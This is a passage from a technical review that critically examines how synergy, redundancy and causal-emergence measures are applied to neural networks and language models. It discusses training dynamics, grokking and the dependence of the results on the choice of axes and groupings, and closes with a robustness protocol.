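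Synergy was again relatively high away from the first and last layers, but the profile varied more than an inverted U suggests. In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 the synergistic region began early, and in the 14-billion-parameter version it was broad. Synergistic and redundant heads alternated across the intermediate layers of Llama, and the pattern in Gemma was wide and noisy. Zhang and colleagues treat these profiles as versions of the same organisation. That is reasonable if they claim only that the outermost layers differ from the rest, but few possible profiles would contradict that claim.

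They also measured the MLPs, which the original study left out. They used the length of each layer's MLP output as the unit's activity and found that Qwen3-8B shifted gradually from more redundancy in early layers to more synergy in later intermediate ones. Adding the attention output to the MLP output made the middle region stand out more clearly, so the core's sharpness comes partly from attention.

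When Zhang and colleagues removed heads in order of their scores, accuracy on GSM8K fell fastest for the synergistic heads and slowest for the redundant ones, with random removal in between. They left the first and last layers alone, which reduces the influence of depth, but they did not match the selections layer by layer or use surrogates. Their replication shows that other researchers can obtain the pattern on different prompts, but it leaves the same uncertainty as the original study about what the measure detects.

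Their best evidence about the middle layers comes from a test that does not use ΦID. They built word sequences that follow a rule such as ABBA from two separate vocabularies, for example "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil". They then trained a classifier to recognise the rule from a layer's output with one vocabulary and tested it with the other. The classifier was most accurate in the middle layers, where the identity of the visible word was harder to recover. The middle layers thus seem to represent relations between words independently of the particular words. This makes it plausible that these layers combine information, but it does not show that high Syn→Syn is a sign of it.

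### Measurements with other definitions

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) measured synergy by intervention in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model. The task was to complete sentences in which one of two names appears twice, such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. The study took ten attention heads with known roles and replaced the outputs of selected ones with their averages. For each of the 45 pairs, it compared the two heads' combined effect with their separate effects.

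Heads with the same role were mostly redundant, as expected of parts that can substitute for each other. The most synergistic pair was a head in layer 5 that detects repetition and a head in layer 7 that relies on the first head's output to help suppress the repeated name. Both are near the middle of the model, which fits the idea of a core, but the suppression heads were redundant with one another. A head can therefore look synergistic with one partner and redundant with another, and averaging over all partners hides this. Synergy here refers to task performance, so the values are not comparable with persistent synergy between output lengths.

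*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) analyzed groups of three heads, which pairwise ΦID cannot do. Every triple it computed in three models was redundant, which it describes as evidence about early layers. That would be consistent with a redundant periphery, but the estimates may have reached the maximum that the sample size allows. In BERT's first layer, the mutual information of nearly every pair was 6.215, the natural logarithm of 500. If the estimator counted 500 samples as 500 different states, every triple would look redundant regardless of what the heads do.

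Another line of work starts from integrated information theory, Tononi's proposal that consciousness corresponds to a quantity called Φ. *Superficial Consciousness Hypothesis for Autoregressive Transformers* (2024) approximates Φ by dividing a system in two and calculating whole-minus-sum integrated information for the halves. It takes the final value from the division that loses the least information, after correcting for how the system is divided. A model with 128 heads has about 10³⁸ possible divisions, so a full search is impossible. *Toward IIT-Inspired Consciousness in LLMs* (2026) avoids the full calculation for the same reason. It computes a simpler quantity, intrinsic information, for each output token and uses it as a reward in training. The paper states that a model with these features need not be conscious.

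## Following synergy as networks learn harder and more varied tasks

In Pythia-1B, the inverted U of synergy across layers appeared only during training. This raises the question of whether learning increases synergy in general, and whether harder or more varied tasks require more. Most researchers have studied this in small networks, because they can train many copies and change one condition at a time. Some found that synergy rises and others that it falls, but much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things.

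### More inputs and more tasks

Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2024), in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, trained networks with one or two layers of ten neurons. For each pair of neurons in a layer, they calculated how much redundant and synergistic information the pair carried about the whole next layer. They averaged these amounts over pairs and divided by the mutual information, so their values are proportions rather than bits. They used MMI and repeated most calculations with I_min.

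One set of experiments used Animal-AI, a simulated 3D environment. An agent stands on a platform with one pit in front of it and another behind, only one of which contains a reward. The barriers to its left and right can each be a wall or cardboard boxes, and the exclusive-or of the two determines which pit has the reward. After learning this task, some agents moved on to a version with a third barrier, where the reward's location depended on the parity of all three. Others kept two barriers but had to cross longer and longer platforms.

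Synergy rose in the agents that got a third barrier, even though they never fully mastered the new task. It did not change significantly in the agents that got longer platforms, although they learned every length. Having to use an additional input therefore raised synergy, while learning additional tasks alone did not.

Other experiments used NeuroGym, a collection of tasks from neuroscience. Recurrent networks with ten neurons received two groups of inputs, which Proca and colleagues call modalities. In each trial, a network had to decide which of two stimuli in one modality was stronger, and in some tasks also ignore stimuli in the other modality. Each network learned two tasks, either one after the other or interleaved. When the tasks used different modalities, networks that learned them one after the other partly forgot the first task and had less synergy than networks with interleaved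 training. When both tasks used the same modality, whether training was interleaved made no difference. Among networks with interleaved training, those that had to handle both modalities had more synergy.

Proca and colleagues conclude that synergy supports the integration of modalities. But none of the NeuroGym tasks requires the network to combine the two modalities, since every trial involves comparing stimuli within a single modality. The network only has to keep both available, and MMI can count that as synergy. If one neuron passes on a bit from the first modality and another passes on an independent bit from the second, we have the two-bit copy again, and MMI counts half of the information as synergy although the bits never interact. If both neurons pass on the same bit, MMI counts none of the information as synergy.

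I_min gives the same values in both cases, so repeating the analysis with it doesn't address the problem. The same explanation could apply to the third barrier in Animal-AI, because synergy could rise as soon as the network starts passing on the third bit. A redundancy function that satisfies independent identity would help distinguish combining signals from carrying more of them.

These modalities are also very simple, just two groups of numbers. Proca and colleagues mention Gato, a single network that captions images, answers questions, plays games and controls a robot arm, as an example of a system whose information processing is poorly understood. They did not measure it, so their results do not show whether large multimodal models rely on synergy. A direct test could give a model a word and a picture and ask whether they match. If half of the pairs match, and each word and each picture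 appears equally often in matching and mismatched pairs, neither input alone carries information about the answer. Any information about the answer must then come from combining the two.

### Dropout and the removal of neurons

Dropout switches off a random selection of neurons at each training step, so that the network cannot depend on any one of them. Proca and colleagues trained networks with dropout probabilities of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 on the exclusive-or gate and on a copy gate, which outputs its first input and ignores the second. Dropout raised the share of redundancy in the hidden layers for both gates. This is good evidence of a causal effect, because the networks differed only in the amount of dropout and their random starting weights. A plausible mechanism is that information survives the loss of a neuron only if other neurons carry it too.

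In the copy networks, dropout also reduced the redundant and synergistic information that the two inputs carried about the first layer, but it did not do so in the exclusive-or networks, which need both inputs. Proca and colleagues suggest that dropout encourages a network to discard inputs it doesn't need and duplicate the information it does.

They then tested whether synergistic neurons matter more for performance. After training, they calculated each neuron's average synergy with the others in its layer and switched neurons off one by one, starting with either the most or the least synergistic. Accuracy fell more when they switched off the most synergistic neurons first, especially on exclusive-or. Networks trained with dropout could lose more of their least synergistic neurons without harm. On the copy gate, these networks could lose more than half of their neurons before performance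 dropped, even when the most synergistic were switched off first. On exclusive-or, they were still sensitive to the loss of synergistic neurons.

The ranking may partly reflect how much information each neuron carries. The hidden neurons were ReLU units, and some ReLU units output 0 for every input. A silent neuron like this adds no information to its partner's, so its synergy under MMI is 0 with every partner, and removing it can't affect the output. The least synergistic neurons would therefore include any silent ones. A fairer test would compare neurons that carry equal amounts of information about the next layer but differ in synergy.

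### Making the label easier to read

Ehrlich and colleagues took the correct label as the target and decomposed the information that a whole layer carries about it. They wanted to know how many neurons an observer has to see at once to get at that information. For each term of the decomposition, let m be the smallest number of neurons that supplies it. Representational complexity is the average of m, weighted by the size of the terms:

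C = Σ m · (size of the term) / I(layer; label).

C is 1 if single neurons supply all the information, as in a one-hot code, where each neuron stands for one label. If four on/off neurons encode 16 labels as binary numbers, C is 1.67. The values also depend on the redundancy function, which here is based on the possibilities that the neurons rule out. When the label is the exclusive-or of two neurons with eight activation levels each, C is 1.89 rather than 2. With on/off neurons, the same function gives only 1.42, even though an observer still needs both neurons to learn anything about the label, so C is not a literal count of neurons.

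Ehrlich and colleagues trained 20 networks to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST. Three successive layers had only five neurons each, few enough for a full decomposition. C fell during training and was lower in later layers. Ten networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, showed the same pattern, except that C rose slightly before falling.

The hidden layers' C might have declined only because those layers came to resemble the output layer, which used a one-hot code. To test this, Ehrlich and colleagues trained other networks to output each digit as a binary number, a code with a C of 1.46. C in the hidden layers rose briefly around epoch 10 but still fell below 1.46, so the output format does not fully explain the decline.

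However, C can fall without generalisation. When Ehrlich and colleagues gave the training images random labels, which a network can only memorise, C rose to a peak around epoch 200 as training accuracy improved. It then fell on the training images but stayed higher on the test images, which also had random labels. The decline from layer to layer also depends on the measure. An alternative from Reing and colleagues, which uses conditional entropies instead of PID, fell early in training but did not decline consistently through the layers.

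### Grokking

Sometimes a network fits its training data early, performs poorly on new examples for a long time, and then suddenly improves on them. This is called grokking. Researchers often study it in modular addition, where the answer is the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number, because they have worked out the circuit that some networks learn for the task.

In *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024) trained networks with 250 hidden neurons on addition modulo 97, using 40 per cent of the possible sums. They grouped the neurons into ten clusters and computed the O-information of every subset of clusters with a Gaussian copula estimator. They took the lowest value as the network's synergy and the highest as its redundancy. They scaled both to run from 0 to 1, so their curves show when each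 quantity rises and falls but not how large it is.

The course of training depended on weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. With a weight decay of 0.1, the network started with high redundancy and low synergy. Redundancy then fell as synergy rose, after which both fell and then rose together. Finally, as test accuracy improved, synergy fell and redundancy rose. With a weight decay of 2, synergy rose to a single, higher peak and then declined as test accuracy improved, and the network generalised with less delay. In both cases, synergy was highest before the network generalised well.

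Clauw and colleagues suggest that an early peak in synergy could predict grokking. Networks with a weight decay of 0.1 or 2 had this peak and later generalised, while those with 10 or 50 had lower synergy and never generalised. But very strong weight decay can prevent a network from learning much, which would keep both synergy and accuracy low. A more informative test would use networks with identical settings, only some of which later generalise, and check whether the peak predicts which ones do. Clauw and colleagues call for more models and for statistical tests.

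Clauw and colleagues also extracted the most synergistic clusters at the peak, set all other neurons to zero, and trained the remaining network by itself. With a weight decay of 2, it generalised in fewer epochs than the full network. However, the neurons outside the synergistic group did not perform much worse when trained by themselves. The result shows that a smaller network can learn the task, but provides little evidence that synergy explains the faster generalisation. They call these findings preliminary.

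Pomarico, Cilli and colleagues (2025), in *Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking in tensor network multi-class classification*, studied a different kind of model, the tensor network, which comes from quantum physics and represents a very large table of numbers as a chain of small tables. They trained one to tell dresses, sneakers and bags apart in Fashion-MNIST images reduced to 6 × 6 pixels, and another to identify cropland, olive trees and grapevines in satellite data. Each model gives an input three scores, one per class, and the researchers measured the O-information among these scores.

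On the clothing images, O-information changed from negative to positive around the eighth or ninth training pass, about when the model began to generalise. The satellite model overfitted, and its O-information rose around pass 46 but stayed negative. Pomarico and colleagues conclude that redundancy among the scores is a sign of successful learning, while synergy indicates disorder.

This can't be a general rule, because a perfect classifier breaks it. Suppose that the three classes are equally common and that the model always gives the correct class a score of 1 and the others 0. Each score then has an entropy of 0.918 bits. Any two scores determine the third, so two or three scores together have an entropy of 1.585 bits, and

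Ω = 1.585 + 3 × (0.918 − 1.585) = −0.415 bits.

The scores are synergistic even though every answer is right. Real scores vary more continuously, but the example shows that you cannot tell from the sign of Ω whether a classifier works. The clothing model is also an unusual case of grokking. Its training accuracy levelled off near 70 per cent, so it never memorised its data, and it recognised fewer than 10 per cent of the bags in the test set.

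Rajpal and Goodman also connect their results to grokking. They trained a reservoir computer with 500 recurrent neurons to predict the next step of chaotic systems such as the Lorenz attractor. In a reservoir computer, training adjusts only the layers that read from the recurrent neurons. The macrovariable V summarised the network's narrow trained layer. They interpret the early fall in Ψ as memorisation and the later rise as generalisation. The prediction error fell steadily, without the long delay and sudden improvement that define grokking, so this interpretation rests mainly on Ψ itself.

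Rajpal and Goodman divide Ψ by its absolute value in the first epoch, which makes the rise hard to interpret. If Ψ starts at −40 bits and ends at −20, the plotted curve climbs from −1 to −0.5, yet Ψ stays negative and so doesn't demonstrate emergence. They acknowledge that Ψ can be negative in large systems and use it only for comparisons. But Ψ can also rise without any new synergy if single neurons carry less information about V.

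They therefore analysed the two parts of Ψ separately across trained models and systems. Prediction error was correlated with both parts. It was lower when V predicted its own future well and, for a given level of self-prediction, when single neurons carried less information about V's next value. Their clearest experimental result concerns the architecture rather than Ψ. A network without the narrow layer learned its training data but failed on new projections of the same systems and on systems it had not seen.

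### Selecting for emergence and predicting reward

A measure of emergence can correlate with performance simply because both change during training. The measure is more useful if its early values predict later performance, which Pigozzi and Levin tested. Showing that emergence affects performance requires changing the emergence itself, and Tolle and colleagues came closest to doing this.

In *Evolving reservoir computers reveal bidirectional coupling between predictive power and emergent dynamics*, Tolle, Luppi and colleagues (2026) studied reservoirs of 100 neurons that forecast six chaotic systems. They treated the forecast as the macrovariable and the neurons as the parts. An evolutionary algorithm adjusted five settings, including the strength and density of the recurrent connections, in populations of 100 reservoirs. In each of 3,000 rounds, it compared two reservoirs, mutated some of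 the loser's settings and replaced others with the winner's.

When the algorithm favoured the more accurate reservoir, Ψ rose as the forecasting error fell. When it favoured the reservoir with the higher Ψ, the error fell too, apart from brief spikes. Reservoirs with random connections gave similar results to those with connections modelled on the human brain. This is stronger evidence than a correlation during ordinary training, but the algorithm could change Ψ only through the five settings, which also affect accuracy directly. Tolle and colleagues acknowledge that they may have optimised some hidden variable that drives both Ψ and accuracy.

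Part of the link also comes from using the forecast as the macrovariable. The chaotic systems change smoothly from one step to the next, so an accurate forecast does too. Its present value therefore predicts its next value well, which raises the first term of Ψ. To test whether this explained the whole result, Tolle and colleagues randomly rearranged a trained reservoir's output weights. In a reservoir selected for high Ψ, the trained weights almost always gave a positive Ψ and the rearranged weights never did, so an arbitrary mixture of the neurons is not enough to make Ψ positive. However, the forecast feeds back into the reservoir as its next input, so rearranging the output weights changes the neurons' activity as well as the macrovariable.

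Tolle and colleagues also tested 4,000 reservoirs with random settings. They counted a forecast as emergent if Ψ was positive and as successful if its loss was below 1. In all six systems, the median probability that an emergent forecast succeeded was above 0.8. In four of them, forecasts without emergence usually failed.

But the threshold for success is very low. The loss is the average error in standard deviations, with later errors counting less. A flat line at a system's average value counts as a success, because its average error is at most one standard deviation and its loss is therefore always below 1. The high probabilities show that emergent forecasts tend to stay in a reasonable range, not that they are accurate. The evolutionary results do not have this problem when they are based on the loss itself.

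In a further experiment, Tolle and colleagues selected reservoirs on one system and tested them on others. Selecting for emergence sometimes matched or outperformed selecting for successful forecasts, but not consistently.

Pigozzi and Levin trained agents on six tasks that ranged from balancing a pendulum to surviving in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. For each task, they used two learning algorithms and two architectures, and ran each combination ten times. To measure emergence, they split a layer of 64 units into two groups, averaged the activity in each, and applied ΦID to the two averages. They then added downward causation and causal decoupling. If they used MMI, this sum is not zero for two groups that never interact. In the earlier example of two independent units, it is −c + 2c = c.

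They then trained a model to predict an agent's final reward from the first 20 per cent of its training. Their baselines were entropy, mutual information, autocorrelation, effective dimension and the size of the activations.

| Predictors compared | Result in the six tasks |
|---|---|
| Emergence against the best single baseline | Emergence better in all six |
| Emergence against all baselines together | Worse in four, equal in one, better in one |
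| All baselines with and without emergence | Adding emergence helped in three and made no significant difference in three |

Emergence thus seems to capture much of the information in the baselines and sometimes adds to it. But the baselines omit the simplest predictor, the reward an agent has already achieved after 20 per cent of its training. The model may also have learned to recognise which algorithm or architecture an agent used. If one algorithm produces both higher rewards and a characteristic level of emergence, emergence would predict reward across the pooled runs even if it predicted nothing among agents of the same type. Testing within each combination of algorithm and architecture would rule this out, although ten runs are few for such a test.

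The number of measurements is also unclear. Pigozzi and Levin write that they recorded agents every 5,000 steps of a million-step run, but their total implies 21 recordings per run, or one every 50,000 steps. In that case, the first 20 per cent of a run contains only about five measurements, too few to learn much about features such as the number of peaks, which they used as a predictor.

Pigozzi and Levin also tested whether changes in emergence over a whole run pointed toward higher reward. The alignment score, which can range from −1 to 1, was between 0.35 and 1.00 in five tasks and −0.95 in Crafter. Measured from one step to the next, the score was close to zero. The baselines aligned with reward about as well as emergence did, so the alignment is not specific to emergence. Pigozzi and Levin state that their results don't establish whether emergence drives learning.

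### Why synergy rises in some studies and falls in others

| Study | Parts | Target | Scale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proca and colleagues | Pairs of neurons | The whole next layer | Share of mutual information | Higher with an extra input or modality |
| Ehrlich and colleagues | All five neurons of a layer | The correct label | Average number of neurons needed | Falls, sometimes after a brief rise |
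| Clauw and colleagues | Subsets of ten clusters | None | 0 to 1 | Rises, then falls as the network generalises |
| Pomarico and colleagues | Three class scores | None | Unscaled | Synergy gives way to redundancy in one of two models |
| Rajpal and Goodman | 500 neurons | Next value of a learned summary | Relative to the first epoch | Ψ falls, then rises |
| Tolle and colleagues | 100 neurons | Next value of the forecast | Unscaled | Ψ rises as accuracy improves |

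The findings conflict less than they seem to because the studies made different comparisons. Proca and colleagues mainly compared networks that had learned different tasks, while Ehrlich and colleagues followed networks as they learned a single task. A network trained on a harder task could end with more synergy even if synergy falls during training on every task.

**The choice of target** can reverse the result within a single network. Suppose one layer holds two independent bits, A and B, in separate neurons, and both neurons of the next layer hold their exclusive-or, which is also the correct label. The first layer's information about the label is entirely synergistic, while the second layer's is entirely redundant because either neuron alone gives the label. Synergy about the label therefore disappears from one layer to the next. But if the target is the next layer's state, the first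 layer's information about it is entirely synergistic, and this synergy makes the label easy to read afterwards.

**Pairs and whole layers** can also give different results. If a third neuron in the first layer holds the exclusive-or, A and B still have 1 bit of synergy as a pair, but an observer of the whole layer can get the label from the third neuron alone. Conversely, pairwise measurement misses the synergy when the label is the parity of three neurons, because no pair carries any information about it. Ehrlich and colleagues criticise pairwise sampling for both reasons. They prefer to merge neurons into groups because they can prove limits on the resulting error. If each group contains d neurons, the true complexity lies between the value for the groups and d times that value.

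The measured synergy depends on the redundancy function, even for a simple one-hot code. With three equally likely labels and one neuron for each, Ehrlich and colleagues' measure gives a C of 1 for the whole layer. Any two of the three neurons determine the label, so the pair carries 1.585 bits about it. Under MMI, 0.667 of these bits, or 42 per cent, count as synergy. Under the function that Ehrlich and colleagues use, only 0.138 bits, or 9 per cent, do. A network that moves towards a one-hot code could therefore look highly synergistic in one study and hardly synergistic in another.

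Scaling synergy by a layer's total information can reverse a trend. If the layer's information falls from 2 bits to 1 while its synergy falls from 0.8 bits to 0.6, synergy's share rises from 40 to 60 per cent. A study that reports both bits and shares lets readers see how each changed.

Ψ also falls when redundancy grows, so the early dip in Ψ that Rajpal and Goodman found is compatible with the early rise in synergy that Clauw and colleagues found. The two studies also used different networks and tasks.

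Networks may first combine their inputs, which raises synergy, and then make the answer available in single neurons, which lowers it. This could explain several of these results, including the early peaks in modular addition and the brief rises in representational complexity. To test this explanation, researchers could save checkpoints from a single training run and, at each one, measure synergy about the next layer and about the label, using the same neurons and redundancy function. If the explanation is right, synergy about the label should fall first in the later layers, while earlier layers keep their synergy about the next layer.

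## Testing whether a result survives other units and groupings

Every measure of synergy compares a whole with a list of parts, so a different list can give a different result for the same network. *Disentangled Representations via Synergy Minimization* (Ver Steeg, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with an imaginary language whose speakers call a thing "grue" if it is green by day and blue at night, and "bleen" if it is the reverse. To work out a thing's current colour, they need to know both whether it is grue or bleen and whether it is day or night, and neither fact helps without the other. An English speaker needs only the word "green". Speakers of both languages can make the same predictions, but colour is synergistic only in the imaginary one.

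### Synergy on rotated axes

Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent standard normal variables, and the target Y has a squared correlation of 0.8 with X₁ and none with X₂. By the Gaussian formula, X₁ carries −½ log₂(1 − 0.8) = 1.161 bits about Y. Now replace the two variables by

U = (X₁ + X₂)/√2 and W = (X₁ − X₂)/√2,

which amounts to turning the axes by 45 degrees. U and W are again independent standard normal variables, and together they determine X₁ and X₂ exactly. Each has a squared correlation of 0.4 with Y.

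| Bits about Y | Original axes | Rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| First axis | 1.161 | 0.368 |
| Second axis | 0 | 0.368 |
| Both axes | 1.161 | 1.161 |
| Redundancy (MMI) | 0 | 0.368 |
| Synergy (MMI) | 0 | 0.792 |

The joint information is the same, but about two thirds of it now counts as synergy. Even a rotation of 10 degrees produces 0.08 bits of synergy.

The choice of MMI explains only part of the rise in synergy. *Disentanglement Analysis with Partial Information Decomposition* (Tokui and Sato, 2021) derives limits on synergy that hold for every redundancy function with non-negative terms. Synergy is at least the joint information minus the sum of the information each variable carries alone, and at most the joint information minus the larger of those two amounts. Both limits are 0 on the original axes, and they are 0.424 and 0.792 bits on the rotated axes, so synergy rises by at least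 0.424 bits under any such function.

Ψ also changes when the axes are rotated. Let Y be the next value of X₁, and let the macrovariable V be X₁. On the original axes, V is one of the units and Ψ is 0. On the rotated axes, V is a weighted sum of two units, and Ψ is 1.161 − 2 × 0.368 = 0.424 bits. V then meets the test for causal emergence, although the dynamics are unchanged.

### Which parts of a transformer have their own axes

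The residual stream has no built-in axes. *ARO* (2026) describes a rotational symmetry in transformers that use RMSNorm, which rescales each vector by its root-mean-square size. If you apply the same rotation to every residual-stream vector, from the embeddings through the output layer, and adjust every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream to match, the model computes exactly the same function. Two copies of a model can therefore produce identical outputs for every prompt but differ in the synergy between coordinates 1 and 2 of their residual streams.

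Separately trained models seem to differ largely by a rotation of their activations. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine versions of Pythia-70m that started from different random weights. A sparse autoencoder trained on one version reconstructed another's activations worse than a constant guess would. After a single fitted rotation of the activations, it did almost as well as on the version it was trained on. A finding about particular coordinates is therefore unlikely to carry over to a second training run.

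McCann also concludes that the rotations are completely random, because their distance from "no rotation" and their eigenvalues match those of random rotations. But randomly reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs would give nearly the same figures while leaving the axes intact. The entries of the fitted matrix would distinguish the two, because in 512 dimensions a reordering has only one nonzero entry in each row, either 1 or −1, while the entries of a random rotation are typically about 0.04 in size.

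Training can favour some axes even if the architecture doesn't. Adam, a common training algorithm, scales its steps separately for each weight. In a small matrix-fitting problem, *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) found that rotating the internal axes changed Adam's solution by about a third of its size, while ordinary gradient descent reached the same solution up to rounding error. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reports that a few residual-stream coordinates have unusually large values, which some researchers attribute to the choice of optimizer, and that removing these coordinates noticeably harms performance. The coordinates may therefore be meaningful in a given model, but an analyst has to show this.

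Neurons inside an MLP are different because the activation function acts on each one separately, so rotating the activations before that step would change what the network computes. Researchers call the neuron axes a privileged basis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, show how much the choice of units can matter, although they did not measure synergy. They looked for the smallest set of units in Llama 3.1 8B that could make a verb agree with its subject while all other units of the same kind stayed at their average values. The sets of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than the sets of MLP output coordinates, which lie on the axes of the residual stream.

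Attention heads are also separate by construction, since each computes its own attention pattern. But the length of a head's output is partly arbitrary if it is measured before the output matrix, as Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues do. Stretching the head's value vectors in one direction and shrinking that direction in the output matrix by the same factor changes this length without affecting the model's behaviour. The length after the output matrix stays the same under this change, and also when the whole residual stream is rotated.

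### Searching for the best grouping

Ten units can be sorted into groups in 115,975 ways. Allowing only two groups still leaves 511 ways. A layer of 64 units can be split into halves in about 9 × 10¹⁷ ways.

The highest synergy estimate among many groupings is usually too high. If 115,975 estimates were just independent, normally distributed noise, the highest would be about 4.4 standard deviations above the average. Real groupings overlap, so their errors are correlated and the excess is smaller, but hard to calculate in advance.

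The remedy is to run the same search on surrogate data:

1. Find the highest score in the real recording.
2. Make 99 surrogates and find the highest score in each, letting the best grouping differ from one surrogate to the next.
3. Compare the real maximum with the 99 surrogate maxima. If it is higher than all of them, the p-value is 0.01.

The surrogate test should repeat the full search over groupings on each surrogate, rather than test only the highest-scoring grouping from the real data, because noise partly determined which grouping scored highest. For ten units, this takes 11.6 million evaluations. Choosing the grouping on half of the prompts and measuring it on the other half requires less computation.

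A search for the grouping of states with the highest effective information needs a control, even when exact transition probabilities rule out sampling noise. The search includes the fine-grained description, in which each state is its own group, so the best value can never be lower than the fine-grained one. It will often be higher, even in a random system. Running the same search on untrained networks shows how much of the gain comes from training.

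### What each way of grouping discards

| Method | What the analyst keeps | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Joining units into clusters | The joint state of each cluster | Which unit carries what, and any synergy inside a cluster |
| Principal components | The few weighted sums that vary most | Directions with little variance, even if later layers rely on them |
| Averaging two groups | Two numbers per time step | All differences between units in the same group |
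| Averaging scores over a layer | One score per layer | Differences between heads and between their partners |

Three studies changed the variables before the decomposition. The grokking study of modular addition used clusters, Pigozzi and Levin averaged two groups of units, and Riedl's study of agents that guess numbers used the first principal component as one of several targets. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues summarised the results of the decomposition by averaging ranks within each layer.

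Averaging can remove the signal that a study is meant to detect. Suppose four units are independent and normally distributed, and the target depends on the difference between units 1 and 2, again with a squared correlation of 0.8. Together, the four units carry 1.161 bits of information about the target.

- With the groups {1, 2} and {3, 4}, the difference cancels out in the first average, and the two averages carry 0 bits.
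- With the groups {1, 3} and {2, 4}, the averages carry 0.368 bits, of which MMI counts 0.208 as synergy.

Principal components are also unstable when two directions have equal or nearly equal variance. If the variances are equal, every rotation of the two directions is an equally good solution, and sampling noise determines which one the analyst gets. This is true of X₁ and X₂ in the rotation example, so the measured synergy could be anything from 0 to 0.792 bits. An analyst can detect the instability by recomputing the components on several random halves of the data.

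Joining units without averaging loses no information, but it changes what counts as a part. If the two inputs of an exclusive-or gate are in the same cluster, the cluster is a single source that determines the output, so the synergy disappears. Clustering similar units also hides redundancy, because copies within a cluster count as one source.

This last effect can change the sign of a result. In the earlier example of ten units that share a bit and whose private bits have a persistent parity, Ψ is −4.25 bits. Joining the units into two clusters of five raises Ψ to 0, because the shared bit is subtracted only twice. The first correction by Sas and colleagues gives 0.531 bits in both cases, so reporting the corrected value next to the plain one is a useful check when the number of groups varies.

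Averages over a layer can hide a strong interaction. In a model with 128 heads, if one pair has 1 bit of synergy and all other pairs have none, each head in that pair averages only 0.008 bits across its 127 partners.

### Pairs and larger groups

Most studies measure pairs, which can completely miss a joint effect in a larger group, as the three-neuron parity example showed. Riedl and Rosas therefore interpret the synergistic core as a measure of how dense pairwise synergy is, not of all the synergy among the heads.

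Pairwise measurements can also distort effects that they detect. Suppose ten independent units each have a squared correlation of 0.08 with a target, and together they reach 0.8. This is the rotation example with the signal spread evenly over ten axes instead of two. Proca and colleagues define a layer's full-order synergy under MMI as the information in all its neurons minus the information in the best set that leaves one out. By this definition, 0.243 of the layer's 1.161 bits, or 21 per cent, are synergistic. In any pair, the share is 52 per cent. Both percentages describe the same layer, so readers can't directly compare percentages from studies that measure synergy at different orders.

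Measured redundancy also depends on how the units are grouped. If we add an eleventh unit that equals the scaled sum of the other ten, it carries all 1.161 bits by itself. Its redundancy with any one of the ten is only 0.06 bits under MMI, but it is entirely redundant with all ten together, so a later layer could do without it.

Tokui and Sato observed such a discrepancy in trained variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers called latent variables and then reconstruct it. On computer-generated shapes, a version called FactorVAE scored higher than a rival when the metric compared latent variables two at a time. But it scored low when the metric compared each variable with all the others together, because it had spread copies of the same information over several variables.

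Measuring triples as well as pairs is a practical first step for a large network. For a small number of groups, an analyst can compare each unit with all the rest, as Tokui and Sato do. This requires only three mutual information values per unit.

### Studies that varied their choices

| Study | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Proca and colleagues | Pairs or whole layers; I_min or MMI | Dropout and task had similar effects; MMI gave slightly more synergy |
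| Ehrlich and colleagues | Five sampled neurons or five joined pairs; a measure without PID | Complexity fell during training with both groupings; the other measure lost the ordering of layers |
| Tokui and Sato | One variable against another, or against all the rest | The ranking of some models changed |
| Riedl | Three targets; I_min or MMI | Evidence of emergence remained |
| Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues | Heads or experts | Both gave an inverted U |

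These checks are useful, but several are weaker than they appear. For example, agreement between I_min and MMI is weak evidence because both can count independent sources as redundant. Riedl and Rosas recommend using a second redundancy function from a different family that could give a different result.

The heads and experts being compared also came from different models, with the experts from DeepSeek V2 Lite and the heads from other models. To test whether the choice of units affects the result, one would need to measure heads and experts in the same model on the same text.

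Proca and colleagues say that their results are consistent across a discrete and a continuous estimator. According to their methods section, they used bins for the logic-gate and Animal-AI experiments and a Gaussian copula for the NeuroGym experiments, so the agreement is across different tasks rather than between two estimates for the same network.

Ehrlich and colleagues' results are more informative because they compared two reductions of the same ten-neuron layer. Random samples of five neurons gave widely scattered values, while joining the neurons in pairs gave a curve much like the one from layers small enough to analyse in full. The decline during training appeared with both reductions, so it is a safer finding than the order of the layers, which depended on the measure.

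### A robustness protocol

The changes a result should survive depend on the claim. A result about a whole layer should hold when the analyst rotates the axes or groups the units differently. But if the claim is that particular neurons are special, the result should disappear when the analyst replaces them with random mixtures of neurons, since a result that persists would show that any mixture works just as well. The analyst should write down the expected outcome of each test before running it.

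1. Fix the units, the number that represents each unit, the target and the grouping before looking at the results, and give a reason for each. Riedl and Rosas also advise running the whole calculation on simple systems with known answers, such as the exclusive-or gate and a system with only unique information. MMI fails the second of these tests, which tells the analyst what kind of error to expect.

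2. Apply about 100 random rotations and see where the original value falls among the results. A Gaussian estimator needs no new recordings for this, since rotating the covariance matrix is enough. A copula estimator has to rank the rotated activations again. For measures over time, the rotation must be the same at both time steps. If the original axes of the residual stream give a typical value, the result says nothing about those coordinates in particular.

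3. Repeat the analysis with random groups of the same sizes, and with one other kind of unit in the same model. If the grouping came from a search, use surrogates with the same search or prompts that the search did not see.

4. Change the redundancy function. The limits from Tokui and Sato are a useful addition because they cover every function with non-negative terms. If the lower limit on synergy is above 0, the presence of synergy doesn't depend on which of these functions the analyst prefers, apart from estimation error. They apply to PID and not to the single terms of ΦID, which can be negative.

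5. Run an untrained network of the same architecture on the same text, and compute surrogates for both networks. The untrained network shows what the architecture and the input produce without learning. The surrogates are still necessary because training can change autocorrelation.

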